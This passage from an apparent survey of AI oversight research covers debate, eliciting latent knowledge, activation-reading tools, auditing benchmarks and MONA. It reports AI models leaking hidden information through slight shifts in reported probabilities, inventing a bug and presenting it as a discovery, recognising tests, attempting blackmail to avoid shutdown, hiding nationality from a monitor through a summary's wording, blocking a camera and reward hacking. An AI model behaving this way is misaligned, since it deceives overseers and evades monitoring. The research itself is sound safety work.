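A debate can also reach the right verdict and still have a side effect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has to show a bridge is unsafe. Many accurate arguments would show this, and the AI can choose those that also suggest the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked it to judge. Similarly, an AI that defends a new rota could draw all its evidence from one nurse's shifts. Every figure would be right, but the manager might start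 to doubt the nurse.

Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about the 2024 debate protocol. In each round, one AI reports the probability of the next step in a computation, and the other can challenge the report if it is too far from the truth. The first AI shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Small enough shifts fall within the tolerance for honest sampling error and hardly affect the verdict. The information they carry about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift.

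In this model, the information leaks slowly. For the least sensitive computations the theorem covers, the largest shift it shows to be harmless to the verdict is 1/2,400, and shifts of that size would take on the order of six million rounds to convey most of the hidden fact. However, an AI has much more freedom in ordinary language than in choosing a single number. The proof also shows only that the record contains the information, not that the information changes what a judge believes. As a partial remedy, the second AI could challenge the average error over many rounds. Averaging over 10,000 rounds exposes steady shifts about 100 times smaller than a single round can, but it gives the verifier more work.

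### Debates in front of people and AI judges

Proofs about debate assume that the judge can settle the last claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge debates, using five experiments with 507 participants. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten questions about each, with one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The participants were not experts, and about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

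| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last improvements are statistically significant. The third row measures whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Its 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with no benefit. The improvement in the first row overstates how much the debate helped. Guessing would give 50%, so a debate that only made people abandon their first answers and guess would also have raised their score. After the debate, people did 7.6 points better than guessing and were still wrong 42% of the time.

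In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all answers. An overseer could therefore accept the confident answers more readily and have someone else check the rest, although only 28% of answers met that threshold.

AI judges varied much more. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The better models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain than people did. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones. When three copies of the same model had to agree on an answer, discussion made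 them less accurate. The loss came from panels in which two of the three copies started with a correct general belief about the topic. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

### Debate as a training signal

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when an AI judge benefits from debate. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. The judge received arguments from either the solver alone or the solver and a critic, which could agree with the solver. The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two.

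In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Judges in these pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

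A judge that works well at first may fail once an AI trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model acted as the judge and set the reward without access to the correct answers. When the judge read only the solutions, its approval rose during training while the solver's accuracy eventually fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers added a critic that received whatever share of the reward the solver did not.

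| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but it matters more that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because a developer without the correct answers could not tell when to stop training. The result depended on limiting the length of critiques, and the researchers tested limits of up to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will usually lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues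 in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

All three sets of experiments test whether a judge benefits from hearing the other side. None of them has the AIs narrow a long argument to a single claim over many rounds, so they provide little evidence for or against the step the theory depends on. The questions also had known answers, unlike the manager's question about next year's call system.

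### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Splitting a plan can leave pieces that are short but still hard to judge. For example, a nurse might misjudge the claim "residents will be content with fewer visits." In the theorems about debate, the person's verdict on the last claim is correct by definition. If people consistently misjudge such claims, even a perfect debate will reach the same wrong answer.

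*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a broader objection to a plan to have AIs do most of the research on whether the next generation of AIs is safe. Parts of that research lack clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One example is estimating how much a test in an artificial setting reveals about behaviour in the real world. Scientists in other fields have made similar misjudgements, such as the 19th-century belief that light travels through an invisible ether, and later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that correction might come too late in AI safety research if people have already deployed a dangerous AI because of the mistake.

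Their second point is about recombining the parts. Suppose five AI reports each conclude that residents will still be able to call for help, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all five are wrong once in 100,000 times. But if all five rely on the same staffing forecast, and that forecast has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every report wrong, they all fail at least 5% of the time, or 5,000 times as often. A reviewer who checked each report separately would miss this, because each report's stated 10% risk is correct. Shared errors are likely when copies of one model write the reports, since the copies have the same training data and weights.

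Dependence can also make a plan safer than it looks. If a plan needs 1,024 claims to hold and each has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 64% when the errors are independent but only 0.1% when they always occur together. If no two errors ever occur together, at least one error is practically certain. Overseers can therefore know the exact risk of every part and still know almost nothing about the risk of the whole plan.

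Bowkis and colleagues conclude that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Stability addresses part of this objection because its definition allows errors to coincide in any way. If any one of three safeguards is enough and each fails at most 5% of the time, all three fail together at most 5% of the time, however strongly their failures are linked. Independence would lower that limit to one in 8,000, but an overseer can rely on the 5% limit without assuming independence.

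Stability cannot correct an error in the 5% estimate itself. If everyone who assesses the safeguards shares a mistaken idea of how residents behave in an emergency, all three figures may be too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their protocol does not solve. Bowkis and colleagues show one way decomposition can fail, but their argument is conceptual and does not measure how large such errors are or how often decomposition would fail.

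### Proofs that a machine can check

A chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold is the worst case for debate, but it is routine for a proof assistant. Lean, one such program, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. A person who trusts Lean can rely on the theorem without following the proof, even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to depend on every step, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

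Their own paper illustrates the benefit. The earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting arguments that one author had not fully understood.

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, not whether the statement expresses what the person meant, so the person still has to read the statement. Zhang and colleagues note this weakness in a system that translates informal proofs into formal ones. The nursing home could formally state that every resident has a working button and that at least two nurses are always on duty, and an AI could prove that its rota meets both conditions. The manager would not have to trace the rota through the year, but she would still have to decide whether those conditions are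 what the residents need.

Nobody knows how to write "good for people" as a formal statement. A designer who tried would have to substitute a definition, which could contain the same structural error as the value model. If the definition equated distress with button presses, an AI could validly prove that removing the buttons reduces distress to zero. Formal proof is therefore most useful for checking the parts of a plan that people can specify exactly, such as whether two contracts leave a gap between them.

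### Plans that nobody questions

Debate can help the manager recognize a harmful plan only if she hears a debate about it. If she has time for 100 debates a day and the AI makes 10,000 plans, she can cover 1% of them, the same share as when she read the plans herself. If a debate took her a tenth as long as reading the plan, she could hear 1,000 a day, and a random sample of that size would include 10% of the harmful plans. An AI judge could hear a debate about every plan, but the home would first have to find out whether debate makes that judge more accurate.

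Someone also has to ask the right question. A debate about whether the year of changes saves money could run for ten rounds and end with a correct verdict without either side mentioning the call system. The critic could raise it only if the rules let it object to any harm and it recognised this one as harm. A critic with the same value model as the planner would not recognise it, because it would see nothing wrong with a year in which nobody presses a button.

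The heat-wave plan would hardly need a debate, since any nurse who saw it would object. But the AI might disconnect the buttons within minutes of the power cut, on a night when the few staff on duty have no reason to ask what it is doing.

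## Reading the conclusion inside the model

The AI that planned the year of changes may already have worked out that the call system would fail, because it had to predict how often residents would press their buttons. If overseers could read that prediction from the AI's internal computation, the manager would not have to trace hundreds of contracts or need a critic to find the flaw. This is one aim of interpretability, which explains a model from its internal computation instead of its outputs alone.

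### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera, and the AI operates many anti-theft devices in combinations too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. People rate how good such videos look, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

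Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so people rate them equally. But the predictor could hardly forecast the video after the tampering without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense, it has information about the theft. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds plans that fool them.

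"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases they can label with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they cannot label.

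Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | What the video shows | Where the diamond is | Translator: is it there? | Simulator: is it there? |
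|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | The diamond | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | An empty pedestal | Gone | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering | An obvious photograph | Gone | No | No |
| Perfect tampering | The diamond | Gone | No | Yes |

People can label every case except perfect tampering, so both reporters get the highest possible score in training. More labelled cases of the same types would not separate them. If people also mislabel some cases because the video misled them, training favours the simulator, just as it favoured the AI that told its trainer what she wanted to hear. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because the equal scores are enough to mean that nobody can count on getting the translator.

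The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One of the winning ideas in its *ELK prize results* is to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen with a false picture on it, a little faster at each attempt. In the first nine attempts, the camera records the screen going up. In the tenth, the screen rises between two frames, so the camera misses it. The translator answers every time that the diamond is gone. The simulator gives the same answer nine times and then switches to "still there", although almost nothing has changed, so the penalty would count against it.

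The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so a tiny change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world. A translator that answers honestly must then change its answer abruptly, and it is penalized for doing so.

This argument doesn't show that real predictors work that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that would fail on even one plausible predictor. A method without such a guarantee could still be useful if it usually works. To find out whether a method does, researchers mostly experiment on models in which they have planted secrets.

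### From activations to words

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) concede in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that in many settings reading it gives the same insight as their tool for reading activations. But OpenAI has reported that written reasoning is harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra.

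A model's activations may contain conclusions that the model never writes down. At each word and each layer of the network, the activations form a list of thousands of numbers. We can picture this list as an arrow, and particular directions often correspond to particular concepts. Current methods for reading activations differ mainly in their inputs and outputs.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
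|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Activations from a middle layer | The words the model would choose next if the remaining layers did nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | The few learned features, such as "AI regulation", that are active |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in ordinary language |
| Jacobian lens | Activations from a middle layer | Words the activations tend to make the model say, now or later |
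| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations | A description from which another model can reconstruct the activations |
| Maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) | Any direction in the space of activations | Text that makes the model's activations point that way |

### Asking questions about another model's activations

An activation oracle comes closest to the reporter in the vault. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to read. The copy's prompt contains a question and several placeholder words. Early in the copy's computation, the software adds the other model's activations at the placeholders:

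h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is an activation from the other model. The formula scales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from different sources reach the oracle at a similar strength.

The oracle then trains on about a million examples of three tasks. It answers questions about the instructions another model received, such as what tone to adopt. It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. It also predicts up to 20 words or word fragments that came just before or after the text that produced the activations. None of the training activations come from models with planted secrets.

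In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction given in code, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Researchers also trained models on facts about fictional people, and the oracles recovered some of these facts from a prompt that contained only the person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These answers cannot have come from the prompt's text, so the oracle must have read something the model had added.

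The oracle often guesses wrong, and its training does not teach it to say when it is unsure. Bauer and colleagues also found it vague, and they point to a problem they call text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that. An overseer could learn as much by reading the text herself. To discourage this, they had a language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

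Asking the same question repeatedly can show which answers to trust. On a secret-word task, the original oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that appeared at least eight times, 94.3% of those answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

Oracles can also rank cases for review. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), oracles averaged 0.849 over five tests, which included sycophancy and reward hacking. That score means a random problem case ranks above a random harmless one about 85% of the time, while guessing would score 0.5. Suppose an oracle ranked the nursing home's 10,000 daily plans this well, and its ratings of harmful and harmless plans followed bell curves of the same width. The top 100 would then include about one of the five harmful plans each day, and the manager would miss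 the other four. A random 100 would include one harmful plan about every 20 days.

### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a question. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an activation h at a given layer would change the model's final layer, at the same word and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

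J = average of ∂(final-layer activation) / ∂h

Multiplying h by J and applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model output in some context, even if not in this one. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one prompt.

In one example, a user mentioned having taken Tylenol and said the pain was gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, before the user had asked anything, the lens produced "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its approach, and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception.

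Such readings can also show that a test is misleading. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never tried to in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while it read the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for such words from its activations, it remarked that this was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. If the runs were independent, finding no attempts in the original 180 would have put the rate of blackmail below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. Removing the directions alters the model, so 7% isn't a forecast for real use. But a nursing home that simulates a heat wave to test its AI should still worry that the AI may recognise the simulation.

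A list of words leaves much to interpretation. In these examples, "fake" refers once to a bug the model is inventing and once to a scenario it doubts. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token. Gurnee and colleagues warn that automatic computation can bypass the representations the lens reads, and that well-practised misbehaviour might too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its summary of the work that the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked those representations. If rearranging contracts is as routine for an AI as grammar, the lens may show nothing unusual.

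Other methods identify more of what a model represents but does not state. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on one model in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. Some prompts required an unstated intermediate step. For example, the model had to work out that the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" is a bear before naming the state with a bear on its flag. Other prompts were short passages about something that was never named in the text, such as a war.

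| Method | Named the intermediate step | Named the unstated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language autoencoder | 81.5% | 48.0% |
| MAEM | 50.0% | 28.4% |
| Jacobian lens, several layers | 41.3% | 15.7% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 20.7% | 10.8% |

The natural-language autoencoder wrote about four times as much text as the MAEM, which gave it more chances to mention the right word. Its descriptions are also harder to verify than a MAEM's text, which an overseer can check by running it through the original model and seeing whether the activations point in the intended direction.

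### How much the tools help an auditor

A tool that reads activations well is useful to overseers only if someone can use it to find a fault in a model. *AuditBench* tests this on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests. It planted each behaviour in two ways. One version of the model was trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 invented documents that reported the behaviour in earlier tests. Each version was then trained not to confess, either by imitating answers that revealed nothing or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

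The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In each set of runs it had one additional tool, and it made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper writes many conversations, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
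| A helper writes many first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from the Petri auditing system | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that read or alter activations helped with only one group of models, those that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. For that group, they raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. After the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

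Part of the harm came from false leads. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent time investigating them. The auditor also failed to follow up on useful evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might do more with the same tools, so these results do not show how much information the activations contain.

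### Blind spots and damaged test models

It seems natural to train an oracle on the very model that overseers want to audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at finding what the model hides. They trained copies of a small model to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of different copies. The clearest results come from copies that trained only on the hiding game and still gave hints:

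| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the hidden word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy that hid a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy that hid the same word | 35% | 51% |

Simple classifiers could still detect the word in the activations of the oracle that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. One plausible explanation is that a concept present in every training example does not help the oracle distinguish the examples, so the oracle learns to omit it. The differences were smaller for copies that refused to discuss the secret, and the experiment covered only one base model. Even so, an overseer cannot treat an oracle's failure to report a concept as evidence that the model does not contain it.

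Bersia and Gaintseva's best oracle came from a version of the model that predated the secret. Developers may have no such version if the fault arose gradually during the AI's main training.

The models used in these tests can also make the results misleading. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. Training them only to show the fault can damage the rest of their behaviour. One released set of models had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and their written reasoning was much less natural than the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better the logit lens tended to reveal its rule. In a separate set of 19 models, the correlation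 between general knowledge and the lens's success was 0.76.

A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a healthy one. A test can also overrate a tool, because training on invented documents left traces in the activations that made some planted behaviours unrealistically easy to detect. The clearest correlations concern the logit lens, so they may not apply to every tool. But they show that a success rate from *AuditBench* or any similar test depends on how the researchers planted the fault as well as on the tool. A value model that went wrong by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to read than any of these test models.

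### When the plan is illegible

If the AI works out the consequences of its year of changes before proposing them, its activations may then contain the judgement the manager needs. She can ask an oracle whether a resident who presses the button in December will reach anyone, without having to understand the contracts. The Tylenol and bear examples show that models can represent an assessment or an intermediate step without stating it, and that tools can sometimes read it.

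Those were single steps within one prompt. No experiment described here recovers a forecast about a long plan, and for some plans the AI may never form one. If it adjusts rotas and contracts one month at a time, choosing whatever lowers the next month's number of calls, it may never represent the combined effect of twelve months of adjustments. The call system would still break, but no single set of activations would contain the conclusion that it will.

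The oracle may also base its answer on how the plan reads rather than on the AI's forecast. An oracle that reconstructs the plan's text and judges it as a sensible reader would is, in effect, the human simulator from the vault. Its answer would be that the call system will work, because every contract looks reasonable. That answer gives the manager nothing to look up, and she cannot tell whether it reflects the AI's forecast or her own opinion. A warning is more useful to her because she can check the reason for it. For example, if the answer is that nobody will come because the lift company's contract has ended, she can look up that contract.

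### When the situation is rare

Overseers need to know that the AI would make a plan like the heat-wave one, but its activations on ordinary days may not contain any trace of it.

*AuditBench* includes a model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Several of the auditing tools read the model's activations on 50 general prompts, none of which would have triggered the favouritism. None of the tools that use activations helped the auditor find it. A tool that lets the model write the user's messages did help. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of testing how it treated them. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

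Traces sometimes appear outside the triggering situation. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed "fake" and "secretly" as the model began answering ordinary coding requests with no test to cheat on, but it showed no such trace on requests unrelated to coding. An auditor who sampled only general conversation would have missed the fault, while one who tried any coding request might have found it. How far a trace extends probably depends on how the model acquired the behaviour, and an overseer doesn't know that in advance.

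Another option is to examine the weights, which are the same whether or not the trigger is present. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 backdoors, each making a model write certain words after a trigger. Each backdoor was a small addition to the weights, made up of one direction that detects the trigger and another that produces the response. They gave each direction to the MAEM, which wrote text to match it.

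| Type of trigger | Samples that named the trigger | Samples that named the response |
|---|---|---|
| A topic, such as Norway or violins | 69% | 85% |
| A three-digit code | 0% | 21% |

The method never found the codes, but in about a fifth of the samples it revealed what the code would make the model write. That could be enough to warn an overseer that something is there. The 69% figure depends on the auditor knowing which way round to read the direction, and it falls to 35% without that knowledge. These backdoors were about as simple as possible, and the researchers knew exactly which weights to examine, whereas an AI's ordinary training changes billions of weights at once.

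A heat wave combined with a power cut is closer to a topic than to a code, which is encouraging. But the nursing home's AI may have no stored trigger. If its value model treats fewer button presses as better, it applies the same rule every day, and the emergency is only the first time that rule leads it to favour disconnecting the buttons. Searching the weights for anything about heat waves would then find nothing suspicious. The overseers would do better to look for the everyday rule and ask what the AI would recommend under it in an emergency. Methods that estimate the probability of a rare output from activations would not identify that question for them either.

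Overseers could also run a reader on the activations behind every decision, including the one in a million that the AI makes on the night of the heat wave. At 10,000 decisions a day, a reader that wrongly flagged one harmless decision in 1,000 would send the manager about ten false alarms a day, or 1,000 for every real emergency. She could handle that many, but the reader would also have to recognise a kind of harm that none of its tests included, which is harder.

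### Whether a structural error would look like an error

In the experiments that found words such as "fake" and "secretly", the model represented something as deceptive. An AI that mistakes silence for contentment isn't trying to deceive anyone, so its activations might contain "calm" and "improvement" as it plans to remove the call buttons, and an overseer looking for signs of deception would find none.

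Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model whose developers had taught it that the systems that rate chatbots have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to cater to these biases, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. If it had learned to favor chocolate without being taught that the preference came from a bias in the rating systems, the lens might have shown only "chocolate".

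Overseers can learn more by asking about facts than by asking for verdicts. Christiano and colleagues focus on questions about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still there, and leave people to decide how much the answer matters. The value model may be wrong even when the predictions it relies on are right. In that case, what overseers could learn depends on what the AI represents.

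| What the AI represents | What overseers could read |
|---|---|
| The buttons will not work, but this has no weight in its value model | The fact that the buttons will not work, which a nurse would recognise as harmful |
| Only the number of presses | That the number will fall to zero, but not why |
| "Nobody needs help" and "nobody can call for help" as the same state | Nothing that separates the two |

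The vault argument suggests that a capable AI would usually be in the first situation. An AI that correctly predicts zero presses after a maintenance contract ends has probably represented the broken buttons somewhere, just as the predictor had to represent the tampering. But Carey's example of an AI that treats two different actions as one shows that a model may not make the relevant distinction, in which case no reader can extract it.

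The wording of the question matters even when the model contains the relevant fact. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it may use words in the same way. If the manager asks whether residents will be distressed, and the model's idea of distress is the number of button presses, an accurate translation of its judgement is "no". She would learn more by asking how long a resident who falls at night will wait for help.

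Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots in their oracle, which failed to report the one concept that was present throughout its training. A structural error could be present in the same way. If an AI always equates silence with contentment, it does so in every activation an oracle could learn from. They tested only single words, so it remains a conjecture that an oracle would also miss an assumption about people. If it did, asking the same question ten times would not help, because all ten answers could leave out the same thing.

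## Acting only on conclusions that people can judge

If neither debate nor interpretability reveals a conclusion to overseers, the AI can still refrain from acting on it. The manager can turn down plans she cannot judge without knowing what a year of changes would do. Designers can try to build in this restraint by making the AI plan cautiously in unfamiliar cases, rewarding it only for steps or answers that someone can judge, or training it to ask at the right moments.

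### Caution where the stated reward is no guide

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that rewards arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Alice's function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it.

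Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence only about the environments she had in mind. On a map without lava, a reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that rewards it. Alice could have meant either, so the robot should consider both equally likely, whatever value her function gives lava.

Suppose the gold is worth 10 and each step subtracts 0.5. A short route takes four steps, one of them across unknown red ground, while a long route takes eight steps on dirt. Three values for the red ground fit Alice's function equally well.

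| Value of crossing the red ground | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −12 | 6 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| +20 | 28 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 6 |
| Worst case | −12 | 6 |

A robot that goes by the average takes the short route, because the average does not show how far apart the possibilities are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one. This avoids a loss of 18 if the red ground is lava, but gives up 22 if it is a second pot of gold.

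The worst case also depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. If staying at the start scores zero, a very uncertain robot tends not to move. In the researchers' comparison, the robot did best when its typical behaviour in training scored zero, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Neither default is always safe. For example, a medicine dispenser that does nothing when uncertain may withhold a dose that a resident needs.

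In simulations on small maps, cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They did so even when they had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The nursing home's AI could make a similar mistake if all its candidate value models count only button presses, because disconnecting the call buttons would then look excellent even in the worst case. If at least one candidate also gives weight to whether the buttons work, disconnecting them has a terrible worst case, and the AI leaves them on even though nobody has ever judged a case involving a heat wave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward among its candidates.

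### Rewarding steps that look good in advance

Caution in unfamiliar situations does little to prevent the year of changes, because every step looks familiar. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method to address such plans, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps in combination.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI gets credit for what a step leads to:

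credit for a step = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast by the overseer:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, which she makes without seeing the results of the AI's action. The AI can still learn long plans, but only to the extent that she can see why each step helps.

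For example, suppose the nursing home's AI ends one of two contracts every month for a year, and the manager finds both options equally sensible each time. One particular sequence of twelve choices leaves the call system without maintenance, and the call buttons stop ringing a few months later. Ordinary training reinforces all twelve choices because the value model gives the silence a very high score. Under MONA, none of them receives extra reward. An AI that chose at random between equally approved contracts would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of producing the harmful sequence that year. The manager is no better at recognising the sequence, but training no longer steers the AI towards it.

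MONA gives much less protection if the harmful contracts also look slightly better to the overseer, because her approval alone would then lead the AI to choose them.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Wrote correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass | Earned less of the training reward but wrote better code |
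| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary's wording | Made decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The loan task shows that a monitor can fail to detect what an agent bases its decisions on. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent soon avoided these penalties, yet it still made decisions that it could not have made without knowing the nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, its summaries described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's.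 When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's results got much worse, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

The problem can return if an overseer waits to see how a plan turns out before approving it. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision, and the score of that decision determined the approval. The agent learned to pass the nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what it achieves.

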